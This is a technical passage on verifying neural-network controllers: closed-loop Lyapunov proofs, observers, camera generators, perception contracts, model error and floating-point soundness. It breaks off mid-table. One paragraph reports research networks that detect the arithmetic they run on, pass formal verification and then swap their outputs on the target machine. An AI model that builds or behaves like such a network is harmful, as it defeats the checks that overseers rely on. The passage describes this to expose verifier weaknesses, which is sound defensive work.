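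The controller can also make the parts of a system depend on each other. Engineers often give a drone one controller for its tilt and a slower one that requests a tilt in order to change the drone's position, so only a few signals pass between the parts. A single network that reads all 12 variables and commands all four rotors makes every part depend on every other, even if the drone's physics would have allowed a clean division.

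### Simpler models and samples

Another option is to reduce the number of variables in the model, sometimes without losing anything. For example, the proof can leave out a drone's horizontal position if the drone only has to hold its height and that position affects neither its motion nor its sensors. Yang and colleagues did this for their drone with sensors, so their model has only four state variables.

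However, most reductions are approximations. The planar drone has half as many variables as a drone in three dimensions because it cannot turn or tilt sideways. A proof about the planar drone applies to the full drone only with a proven limit on how much the omitted motion can disturb the planar motion. This disturbance can then serve as w in the theorem above, but if the limit is large, there may be no region left to certify.

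Sampling avoids the problem of size, because simulating one trajectory takes only slightly longer with 12 variables than with six. It can also give a statistical guarantee. If a million independent random starts all converge, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in a million possible starts fail.

With 12 variables, that small share can still cover a wide range of each variable. A box that is 35% as wide as the region in every variable contains only about 3 millionths of the region's volume, so a million samples might miss it even if every start inside it fails. The guarantee also assumes that the drone's real starting states follow the same distribution as the samples. If gusts repeatedly push the drone into such a box, the failure rate in use could be far higher.

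### The largest proofs so far

The largest of the Lyapunov proofs above that use the plant's own equations is for the planar drone with sensors, which has eight variables. Shi and colleagues verified it in 0.8 hours by checking about 2.7 billion boxes. The certified region fills roughly 0.1% of a box that is already small, with heights within 10 centimetres of the target. The largest full proofs with a directly measured state have six variables.

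These proofs assume that the equations describe the drone exactly and that it moves in 0.01-second steps. They also assume powerful motors. In the six-variable version, each of the two rotors can lift 1.25 times the drone's weight.

The networks are also tiny. For the six-variable drone, Yang and colleagues' controller has two hidden layers of eight neurons, or about 150 weights, and V is a quadratic function rather than a network. For the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, both groups were able to use a neural V and a deeper controller. The number of variables has therefore grown partly because the functions have become simpler.

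Other work handles systems of similar size. The Cersyve benchmark in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe is based on nine safe-control tasks with two to six state variables. Dai and colleagues applied their mixed-integer method to a three-dimensional drone in 2021, which would raise the record to 12 variables. However, their proofs concern a piecewise-linear network that approximates the drone's motion, so they hold for the drone's equations only if the approximation error is small enough. The proof for the 12-variable quadrotor in the ARCH competition uses the equations of motion but covers only five seconds of flight.

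To handle larger systems, Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons as well as state variables, as verifiers already do for images. This may help when most of the difficulty comes from the network, but much less when it comes from the plant. In their drone problem, the controller has few neurons, while the equations of motion multiply the thrust by the sine and cosine of the tilt. Fixing every neuron as on or off would leave those products as hard to bound as before.

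## What changes when the controller sees the world through sensors or a camera?

Most proofs about controlled machines assume that the controller receives the exact state. In f(x, π(x)), the network π takes the same x that the equations of motion use, which keeps the number of variables low. Real controllers receive only sensor readings. An angle sensor on a pendulum measures its position but not its velocity, and a camera supplies only pixels.

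### Estimating the state

Output feedback controls a system using sensor readings instead of its true state. A single reading y = h(x) may fit many states. For instance, a pendulum at 10° could be rising or falling, and only another reading can show which. Engineers therefore usually add an observer, a program that keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and corrects it after every reading.

Yang and colleagues, whose drone with sensors appeared in the previous section, use the observer

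x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t)) + correction.

The first term moves the estimate forward in time using the plant's equations. A small neural network calculates the correction from y − h(x̂), the difference between the actual reading and the reading predicted from the estimate. The formula makes the correction zero when the two readings agree, so an estimate that is exactly right stays right.

The controller acts on an estimate of the state, so the true state alone no longer determines what happens next. The proof therefore has to include the estimation error e = x̂ − x, which doubles the number of variables if the observer estimates the whole state.

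Near zero, the next state of the one-variable plant from the earlier sections is 1.2x + u. If the controller applies u = −0.7x̂, where x̂ = x + e is the observer's estimate, the next state is 0.5x − 0.7e. Suppose the observer halves its error e at every step. V = |x| is then no longer a Lyapunov function, because a state at 0 with an error of 0.5 moves to −0.35, which raises V. V = |x| + 2|e| does work, because its next value is at most 0.5|x| + 1.7|e|, which never exceeds 0.9V = 0.9|x| + 1.8|e|. The motor stays within its limit while V is below 1, so this region is certified. A start at x = 0.5 is in the region only if the first estimate is within 0.25 of the true state.

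For linear plants, engineers can design the controller and the observer separately. This does not work in general for nonlinear plants, so Yang and colleagues trained the controller, the observer and V together. Their controller takes both the estimate and the raw measurement as inputs, so it can react differently to two states with the same estimate. They also had to penalise the observer's prediction errors during training, because otherwise the observer easily became unstable.

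They verified two systems with α,β-CROWN:

| | Pendulum | Planar drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Angle only | Lidar with six rays |
| State variables + errors | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 |
| Box for the state | Angle ±72° | Height ±10 cm, tilt ±36° |
| Box for the error | Angle ±18° | Height ±5 cm, tilt ±18° |
| Verification time | 94 s | 8.9 hours |

The boxes also limit the speeds and the errors in the estimated speeds. The pendulum's motor has only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. It cannot hold the pendulum still at more than about 19° from upright, so a start at a larger angle can be in the certified region only if the pendulum is already swinging back toward upright. Even so, the region reaches the edges of its box in places.

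The drone's certified region is much smaller, filling about 0.0007% of the box. A box 23% as wide in every variable would have the same volume. In simulation, the drone flew well from many other starts, including one where the height estimate was wrong by half a metre.

Both proofs assume perfect sensors. Yang and colleagues allow uncertainty only in the starting state and the first estimate, so the error can shrink to zero. A real lidar adds new errors to every reading, and real ground is not perfectly flat. With such errors, a proof could normally show only that the drone stays close to its target height, using the kind of disturbance bound described in the previous section.

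### Why a camera is harder

The lidar proof was possible because a simple formula gives every reading. The length of a ray is the drone's height divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from the vertical, up to the sensor's limit of 5 metres. The verifier can bound this formula like any other part of the computation graph.

There is no formula for the image a camera will produce. An image of a taxiway depends on the aircraft's position, but also on the sunlight, the weather and the skid marks on the ground. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a specification about all images with a car five metres ahead. People understand this, but nobody can write down the set of pixel values it describes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) likewise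 notes that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might encounter.

A closed-loop proof must cover every image the camera could take in every state the machine could reach. Proving pixel robustness is not enough, because it covers only small changes to one known image.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates the images. The test case is a small Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. The state has two variables, the sideways distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A second neural network estimates these as p̂ and θ̂ from the image, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂.

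Katz and colleagues recorded 10,000 images in the flight simulator X-Plane along a 200-metre stretch of one runway and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), in which a generator learns to generate images for a given state and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these from recorded ones. The generator also receives two latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

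The first generator was too complicated for most verifiers, so a simpler one with four hidden layers of 256 neurons was trained to imitate it. Connecting its output to the controller produces a single network with four inputs: p, θ and the two latent variables. The 128 pixels become intermediate values in this network, so the verifier doesn't have to split their ranges.

The proof divides the state space into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, the verifier finds the lowest and highest steering angles that any state in the cell and any allowed latent values could produce. It then uses the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could enter next. The result is a finite map of cells, in which a cell is safe if no route from it leads off the runway.

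Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably with no time to turn. When the aircraft started within 10 metres of the centre line and 10° of the right heading, the reachable set shrank to a small area near the centre after 16 seconds and then stopped changing. This area is forward invariant, so this part of the proof has no time limit.

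Cai and colleagues obtained a tighter result by keeping the connection between the state and the steering angle, and by analysing two steps at once before rounding the result to cells. The final area covered 661 cells with the older method, 383 with the new method analysing one step at a time, and 240 with two steps at a time. The one-step analysis took 51 machine-hours and the two-step analysis took 3,955. The extra precision matters when the controller is worse. For one they had trained for less time, the older method could not rule out the aircraft leaving the runway, but both newer versions could.

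The same four-input network is the basis of LinearizeNN, a benchmark in the verification competition. ArjomandBigdeli and Bak, who proposed the benchmark, approximate the network with a different linear formula in each region of the input space. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula. A closed-loop analysis can then use the linear formulas and the margin instead of the network.

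### Braking for a stopped car

Driving scenes are harder to generate than runways. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that has to stop behind another one. The state is the distance (up to 60 metres) and the speed (up to 30 metres per second), which they divided into 100 × 100 cells. The controller reads a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image 20 times per second.

Simulations found unsafe starts in 3,463 cells. The method proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 (38.7%) undecided. Most of the difficulty came from rounding. A slow car moves much less than the width of a cell in a twentieth of a second, but after rounding, the analysis has to assume that the car may have entered the next cell. After enough steps, the analysis cannot rule out that even an almost stationary car reaches the obstacle. When the controller acted only 10 times per second, the undecided share fell to 7.4%, even though simulations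 found slightly more unsafe cells.

These proofs cover very little variation between images. The generator has four latent variables, which its developers drew from a standard normal distribution during training, but the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. Four random values from the training distribution would all fall within this range about four times in a billion.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled every cell of the grey-image problem, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of it on cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Much of the progress came from working backwards. For 3,774 cells, they bounded the car's motion up to an intermediate time and then showed that the car could not reach a collision from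 there.

The large number of failures is mostly due to the car's limited braking, not the network. In the car model that Akinwande and colleagues describe, full braking decelerates the car at about 7.9 metres per second squared. For roughly 31% of all combinations of distance and speed, even full braking cannot stop the car in time. These cases account for about nine-tenths of the failed cells.

Akinwande and colleagues built a new generator for colour images, called a stochastic world model. Each of its latent variables represents a physical quantity, such as lighting, so a box of latent values corresponds to a range of physical conditions. In a cGAN, a range such as −0.8 to 0.8 doesn't correspond to any known range of conditions, because the latent variables have no direct physical meaning. The new generator also avoids operations that verifiers bound poorly.

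After 550 GPU-hours, the analysis had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Of the remaining 1,825 cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed. The proof allows conditions to change at every step, so the sun could appear and disappear 20 times per second. This makes the safety proofs stronger than necessary, but some failures might require changes that never happen on a real road.

They also had to replace the network that estimates the distance. The original uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, which is difficult to bound. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with a convolutional network but only 10 with the original attention network. Here too, the network that was easier to verify was less accurate. Its average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the attention network.

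### Do the generated images match real ones?

A proof that uses an image generator covers only the images the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues searched all allowed states and latent values for the generated image closest to each recorded one, measured by Euclidean distance between pixel values. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. Using the same measure, they detected that a second generator, trained in a different way, often failed to draw the dashes of the centre line.

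They compared the generator with the images used to train it, which is an easier test than comparing it with new images. They had also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 after early verification results showed that extreme values often produced strange images. This is reasonable if no camera could take those images, and they report that the generator still matched the training images almost as well. But it means they changed which images the verification covered after seeing early results.

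Akinwande and colleagues tested the generators on images held out from the training data. The table shows structural similarity, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images.

| Scene | Generator | Parameters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Simplified cGAN | 232,000 | 0.849 |
| | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | cGAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
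| Braking, colour | cGAN | 3.86 million | 0.489 |
| | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 |

The complete braking proof uses the generator with the lowest similarity in the table. Akinwande and colleagues say that the cGANs reproduce the average brightness of the driving scene but lose its structure. The colour proof uses a much better generator but is unfinished.

Even a high average similarity doesn't guarantee that the controller reacts to both images the same way. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the generator with pixel robustness as future work, which could narrow this gap. If every real image were within a distance r of a generated image for the same state, a proof that also allowed any pixel change up to size r would cover the real images. But researchers can only measure r on samples, and a larger r makes the proof harder.

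The "real" images in all these comparisons come from simulators, X-Plane for taxiing and CARLA for driving. The comparisons therefore don't test how well the simulators match an actual camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces.

The competition's cGAN benchmark, described in the section on image classifiers, is further from a complete system. The network that estimates the distance is the discriminator trained with the generator, not part of a car's controller, and the benchmark doesn't involve motion.

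### Calculating the image from geometry

In a simple scene, geometry can replace the generator. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image in a basic camera model, where f depends on the lens. With f = 100 pixels, a runway edge 10 metres to the side and 50 metres ahead appears 20 pixels from the centre, or 22 pixels if the aircraft moves one metre away from that edge. A verifier can bound this formula much like the lidar formula.

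A geometric model produces a set of images that is exact for the modeled scene, and it avoids the errors that a learned generator might introduce. But someone has to describe every visible object, which is feasible for white lines on a flat surface but not for a street with parked cars, shadows and rain. Katz et al. and Cai et al. both reject geometric models for complex scenes for this reason. Akinwande et al. cite *NNLander-VeriF*, a 2022 framework for vision-based aircraft landing, among the methods that use a formal model of perception. They say these methods either miss some of the variation in real images or are too hard to verify in closed loop.

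### Bounding the error instead of modelling the image

A perception contract sets limits on how far the vision network's estimate may be from the true value. These limits may vary with the state and conditions. The verifier then proves, without modeling images, that the closed loop is safe for every estimate within the limits.

In the one-variable example, the next state near zero was 0.5x − 0.7e. Suppose the contract guarantees only that e stays between −0.1 and 0.1, without requiring it to shrink. If the state is within 0.14 of zero, the next one is too, because 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.14. States slightly further away move towards this range. The proof's only variables are x and e, regardless of how many pixels the camera has.

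The vision network still has to satisfy the contract, and developers normally check this by testing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes a contract as both a specification for testing the learned components and a way to prove the whole system safe. The safety proof therefore depends on an assumption that has only been tested on samples. A contract can also be too pessimistic, because it allows the error to take its worst value at every step, even if the real network's errors would usually cancel out.

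The limits are hard to choose because the network will violate them if they are too tight, and the safety proof will fail if they are too loose. *Refining Perception Contracts* presents an algorithm that adjusts the contract using test data and the safety requirement. Earlier work had covered lane keeping with three state variables. The new method handled an aircraft landing on a runway, with 6 variables, and a drone flying through a series of gates, with 12. The algorithm identifies the states and conditions in which the contract supports a safe landing, and can also find dangerous conditions, such as a low sun.

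### Statistical limits on the error

During a flight, the controller knows only the estimate, so it needs a contract that goes from the estimate back to the true value. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a model that takes the estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. They tested it on a quadcopter landing on a pad, with a controller designed to account for the whole set. The quadcopter landed safely despite the vision errors, while a controller that didn't use the sets failed.

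The probability that every set is right throughout a landing can be much lower than the probability for a single image. Suppose each set has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to contain the true value, independently of the others. A 30-second landing with 20 images per second uses 600 images, so the chance of at least one miss is about 45%. One miss may be harmless if the next image corrects it, but a proof that assumes the sets are always right no longer applies.

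A vision system's errors are unlikely to be independent. A low sun can affect every image during an approach, so a system that is right on 99.9% of images could still be wrong throughout a landing.

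## Does a proof about the model hold for the physical machine?

Every closed-loop proof takes the plant's equations as given, so a proof that is correct for those equations can still be false for the physical machine. Further splitting cannot reveal the error, because the machine is not in the computation graph.

In the one-variable example from the earlier sections, a modest error in the model can make the certificate wrong about the physical machine. The model multiplies the state by 1.2 at every step, and the motor can push back by at most 0.7. If the true coefficient is 1.4, the motor balances the drift at x = 1.75 instead of 3.5, so the region of attraction is half as wide. But the certificate with V(x) = |x| covers every state with |x| < 7/3, including x = 2. From there, the state moves to 2.1, then to 2.24, and never comes back.

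### Adding a disturbance to the proof

The usual remedy is to add a disturbance w to the model, so that the next state is f(x, π(x), w), and to prove stability for every w within some limit. The disturbance can represent wind, errors in the equations, or both. The condition for machines made of coupled parts also works here. If V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), and the disturbance's effect ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, a trajectory that starts with V(x) ≤ ρ stays within that bound. Li and colleagues give α,β-CROWN a box that covers both x and w. At each point in the box, the verifier must prove that V(x) is above ρ, that ψ(w) is above its limit, or that the inequality holds and the next state lies within the box's range for x.

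In the example, w is simply added to the next state, so ψ(w) = |w|. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 7/3, the proof holds for disturbances of up to about 0.23. It therefore covers a true coefficient of 1.3, where w = 0.1x is at most 0.23 in the certified set, but not one of 1.4, where w = 0.2x can reach 0.47.

Choosing a larger κ gives more tolerance but a smaller region:

| κ | Certified states, up to | Disturbance tolerated, up to |
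|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third row does cover a coefficient of 1.4, because 0.2x is at most 0.35 when x is at most 1.75. An engineer who wants that protection has to give up a quarter of the region certified with κ = 0.1.

The guarantee is also weaker than before, because a constant push moves the rest point and the state can't be expected to converge to zero. If |w| never exceeds 0.05 and κ is 0.1, the condition implies that V eventually falls to about 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. This bound is rather loose, since the real state ends up within 0.1 of zero. Li and colleagues mention a similar theorem for disturbances whose total over time is limited, which suits a short gust better than a steady wind.

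Convergence can still be proved if the error shrinks with the state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* allows disturbances whose limit depends on the state. In the example, if |w| is at most 0.05|x|, V still falls by at least 5% per step. V must fall for every allowed disturbance, which makes both training and verification much more demanding, according to the paper.

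Engineers can also treat an uncertain coefficient as an additional input. Whenever it lies between 1.1 and 1.3, V falls by at least 5% per step for every state up to 2.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the unknown part of the plant by quadratic constraints, which are inequalities between squares and products of signals. For example, w² ≤ 0.01x² allows any error w up to a tenth the size of the state x, whatever its cause. The paper trains controllers together with certificates of robust dissipativity, which roughly means that the closed loop never gains more energy than the disturbances supply.

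All of these methods add inputs. Modeling wind as a horizontal and a vertical force raises the planar drone's inputs from six to eight. Dividing each variable into 20 slices then gives 400 times as many boxes, although a force that is simply added to the motion may need far fewer slices.

### Sampling and delay

A continuous-time proof does not automatically apply to a digital controller, because the controller holds its output constant between readings. Suppose a controller sets a cart's velocity to −10x, where x is its position relative to the target in metres. In continuous time, the cart approaches the target from any distance. If the controller reads the position only every 0.25 seconds, a cart that starts at 1 metre travels towards the target at 10 metres per second and overshoots to −1.5 metres by the next reading. By the reading after that, it is at 2.25 metres, and its distance from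 the target continues to grow from one reading to the next. With a reading every 0.01 seconds, the cart would move from 1 metre to 0.9 metres in the first step and converge to the target.

A discrete-time proof includes the interval, but its model of one step is often an approximation. The simplest approximation multiplies the current velocity by the length of the step and adds the result to the position, which ignores acceleration during the step. The planar drone's rotors have a combined thrust of up to 2.5 times its weight, so it can accelerate upward at about 15 metres per second squared. Over 0.01 seconds, the calculated height would be off by up to 0.75 millimetres. This small error can recur 100 times per second, so a rigorous proof has to include it in w.

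Delay is often more dangerous. Near zero, the controller in the one-variable example halves the state at every step. If its command arrives one step late, the next state is 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t−1), and the state oscillates but still converges. If the command arrives two steps late, the oscillations near zero grow by about 6% per step.

Verifiers can represent a fixed delay exactly by treating commands that have been sent but not yet carried out as additional state variables. A drone with two rotors and a delay of three steps needs six additional variables, which doubles the total from six to 12. If the delay varies, the proof has to hold for every delay that can occur at each step.

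### Actuators, friction, contact and wear

Actuator limits are easy to include. The motor limit in the one-variable example is a clip function, and α,β-CROWN supports clipping as well as minima and maxima. Many other effects can be included too, but most of them need inputs of their own. For the planar drone, which has six state variables, the additions might be as follows:

| Effect | How to include it | Extra inputs |
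|---|---|---|
| Thrust limits | Clip the command | 0 |
| Motors that respond gradually | Add each rotor's current thrust to the state | 2 |
| Delay of three steps | Add the last three commands to the state | 6 |
| Changing load | Give a range for the mass | 1 |
| Air resistance | Give a range for the coefficient | 1 |
| Wind | Give a range for two forces | 2 |

A proof with all of these would have 18 inputs. The largest Lyapunov proof described above that uses the plant's own equations has eight.

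Dry friction is harder to handle because the force changes direction abruptly when the motion reverses. Verifiers handle such jumps badly, as with the binarised traffic-sign networks. An engineer can replace the jump with a steep but smooth curve, which introduces another modelling error, or treat the whole friction force as a disturbance. Treating it as a disturbance means giving up a proof of exact convergence, but a real machine with dry friction may stop slightly short of its target anyway.

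Walking robots and robot hands also make and break contact. A simple model treats the surface as a stiff spring whose force is the stiffness times ReLU(depth), where depth is how far the foot has sunk into the floor. A verifier can handle this formula, but the stiffness multiplies any uncertainty in depth. At 100,000 newtons per metre, a box covering depths from 0 to 1 millimetre allows forces from 0 to 100 newtons, about the weight of ten kilograms. None of the Lyapunov proofs in the earlier sections involves a machine that makes and breaks contact.

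Unlike wind, wear accumulates, as it does on the brakes in the barrier-function example. A proof can allow for a range of braking strengths, but somebody has to check that the brakes stay within that range.

Retraining changes the controller instead of the plant. A proof applies to one set of weights, so even a small update requires a new proof, unless the old one allowed for changes. In the one-variable example, if V has to fall by at least 10% for all states up to 2, any controller strength between 0.6 and 0.7 works, and a proof over that range would still hold after retraining within it. According to Ladner and colleagues, the newest version of NNV can analyse changes to a network's weights. But even in a small controller, 150 weights may change at once, so the permitted changes would probably have to be very small. Repeating the original proof after every update is simpler if it took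 a minute, but much less practical if it took 58 hours.

### Learned models of the plant

When the equations of motion are unknown or contain operations that a verifier can't handle, researchers can train a second neural network to predict the next state and use it in place of f.

LSNC-ReLU, the competition benchmark about a simulated drone's stability, approximates the drone's dynamics with a shallow ReLU network, even though the equations are known and Yang and colleagues had extended α,β-CROWN to handle the sines and cosines in them. The complete verification problem has only 275 parameters, and ReLU is its only nonlinear operation, so more tools should be able to read it.

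The benchmark's description gives no limit on how far this network's predictions can differ from the drone's equations. The 68 specifications that two tools proved are therefore proved only for a drone that moves as the network predicts. These proofs serve the benchmark's purpose of comparing verifiers, but they don't certify the drone that the equations describe, let alone a physical one.

When the equations are known, a verifier can close the first of these gaps. The equations and the network are both computation graphs, so the verifier can subtract one from the other and bound the difference over the whole box. That bound becomes the limit on w. The verifier must be able to handle the original equations, but this check may be easier than the stability proof because it doesn't involve V or several steps of motion.

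When a model is trained on measurements from a real machine, there are no equations for the machine from which to subtract the model's, so the error is known only at the measured states. Bounding it at the states in between requires an assumption about how quickly it can change. The usual assumption is a known Lipschitz constant L, meaning the error changes by at most L times the distance between two states. If the measured errors never exceed η and every state lies within a distance r of a measured one, the error is at most η + Lr everywhere.

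Suppose the measured errors in the one-variable example are at most 0.03 and L is 2. To keep the total below 0.23, every state has to be within 0.1 of a measurement, and 24 evenly spaced measurements are enough to cover the certified set. Six state variables with 24 values each would require 191 million measurements. At 100 measurements per second, collecting them would take 22 days of continuous flight, some of it in states from which the drone might crash.

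Measurements also cannot establish L, the limit on how fast the error can change. The steepest change between two measured points shows only that L is at least that large, because the error could change much faster between them. With dry friction or contact, there may be no finite L. An engineer can sometimes derive a limit from physics, such as the greatest force a motor can produce, but then the proof depends on that physical argument as well as on the data.

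### Trials on hardware

Few researchers have tested a formally verified neural controller on a physical machine. One of the best-documented cases is the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar. *Case Study* (2019) fits a simple model of the car's motion, adds a model of what the lidar would measure at each position, and checks a dozen controllers with Verisig, a reachability tool. The car drove at constant throttle. Verisig could handle networks with two layers of 128 neurons and scans of around 40 rays, while the other tools could not represent the lidar model. The paper names the sim2real gap, the difference between modelled and real performance, as one of the main challenges.

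*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that Ivanov and colleagues had verified F1/10 controllers as safe in a simulated environment, but that the real car had accidents on a similar track. Metallic surfaces reflected some of the lidar rays, so the scan showed gaps where there were walls. Accidents fell significantly when the researchers covered the reflective surfaces.

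That failure came from the lidar model, not the equations of motion. A disturbance could in principle represent the failure, but it would have to allow some lidar readings to show open space where there is a solid wall. If too many rays can fail this way at once, no controller that steers by lidar alone can be safe, so the proof would also have to assume a limit on how many rays fail and where.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, give up proof to get a larger region in which a controller is safe with high confidence. They find this region by alternating between training the controller in simulation and checking it statistically. It was 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified region for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a three-dimensional drone. If these figures compare volumes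 over four and 12 state variables respectively, the region is about 1.6 times as wide in each variable in both cases.

In physical experiments, including some with severe changes to the machine's dynamics, the controllers consistently outperformed both classical and learned alternatives. The size of the verified region also reportedly indicates before deployment how good a controller is. These results are encouraging, but the statistical guarantee comes from simulated trajectories, so it depends on the accuracy of the simulator, just as a proof depends on the accuracy of its equations.

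A trial reveals more if engineers record the disturbance as well as the crashes. At each step, they can subtract the predicted next state from the measured one and compare the result with the limit assumed in the proof. One value above the limit shows that the assumption is false, even if nothing went wrong in the trial. Values below it support the assumption only for the states and conditions tested. In the one-variable example with a true coefficient of 1.4, w is 0.2x, which exceeds 0.23 only when x is above about 1.17. Tests that keep the state within 1 of zero would therefore miss the problem, although the system diverges when it starts at 2.

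## Does the proof hold for the software that runs, and can the verifier be trusted?

Even when the plant's equations are accurate, most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. Verifiers can also have bugs. In the regular track of the 2026 verification competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported.

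### The order of additions

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, has 24 binary digits. It can represent 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

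(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0,

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Double precision gives 1 both times, but it has the same problem at 2⁵³.

Every neuron adds up many products, and the order in which it adds them depends on the processor, the software library and how parallel hardware divides the work. On some systems this order changes from run to run, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

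These differences are usually tiny. In the two-neuron example from the first section, F never falls below 0.2, which is more than a million times the rounding error of a single operation. Lyapunov proofs can tolerate less error because their margin shrinks to zero at the rest point. Adjacent single-precision numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.000001 apart, which is as large as the entire tolerance in the tutorial example by Li and colleagues.

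### Bounds that miss the deployed result

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between theoretical and practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that contain the exact result, while a practically sound one computes bounds that contain every result the deployed network could produce. They argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of is practically sound.

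Carefully built verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, but this guarantees only that the bounds contain the exact result. Suppose a verifier adds the three numbers above in the second order. No rounding occurs, so both bounds are 1. If the deployed network uses the first order, its result is 0, which lies outside the bounds. A verifier that used the first order would get bounds of 0 and 2, which contain both results. The verifier therefore has to be given the network's order or allow for every possible order, and even ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways.

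An attacker can exploit this gap. A neuron that outputs 1 on one system and 0 on another can switch on a hidden part of the network. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. Such a network can pass verification and then swap its classes for most inputs on the target machine. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still be analysing a different computation from the one that runs.

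The attacker must design the network and know where it will run, so this attack mainly endangers organisations that use networks from others. However, Szász and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which Shanmugavelu and colleagues produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations. Two earlier attacks, from 2021, were narrower. Jia and Rinard's works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision, and Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver.

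### Verifying the arithmetic that runs

One remedy is to fix the order of operations in the deployed software and have the verifier use the same order with outward rounding. Fixing the order may slow the network, and a new library or processor could invalidate the proof.

Another option is to add a safety margin. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. In the example this is about 4, so the verifier would report a range from −3 to 5, which is safe but too wide to be very useful. Ordinary layers rarely cancel such large numbers, so their margins would be much smaller, but the errors pass through every later layer and may grow. The formula also assumes that the library adds the products in single precision, but some libraries use fewer digits or rearrange convolutions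 in ways that go beyond reordering the sum.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a small step, so additions give the same result in any order unless a number becomes too large to store. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to practical soundness because it can limit the rounding error.

Quantisation, which stores a trained network's weights and often its intermediate values with fewer bits, changes the network. Rounding the two-neuron example to multiples of 0.5 turns the constant 0.2 into 0, so F is 0 for every negative x and the specification F > 0 is false. With 8 bits covering the range from −1 to 1, the steps are about 0.008 and the specification still holds. The proof should therefore cover the quantised network, or at least bound how far its output can differ from the original's. Rounding the intermediate values also creates small jumps, which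 are hard to bound, as in the binarised traffic-sign networks.

A verifier can also analyse the program code instead of an idealised network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in plain C, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The paper uses them to test eight general-purpose software verifiers, which reason about the floating-point operations directly. The code they analyse is closer to what runs, but the largest of these networks is far smaller than VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters.

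### How the competition checks counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the specification's limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because relaxing the limits could make a true specification false. One tool could then prove the original specification while another refuted the relaxed one, and both answers would count as correct.

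In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the specified set. The organisers ignored the tool's reported output and recalculated it on an ordinary processor with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running neural networks. Suppose the specification is F > 0. If the recalculated F is zero or negative, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that answered "proved". If F is positive but no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against other tools.

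Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference calculation rounds too. A verifier could correctly prove that F is positive in real arithmetic and still lose points if rounding turned a very small positive F into zero.

### Wrong answers in 2026

The organisers counted these errors in the regular track:

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
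| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench | 2,637 |
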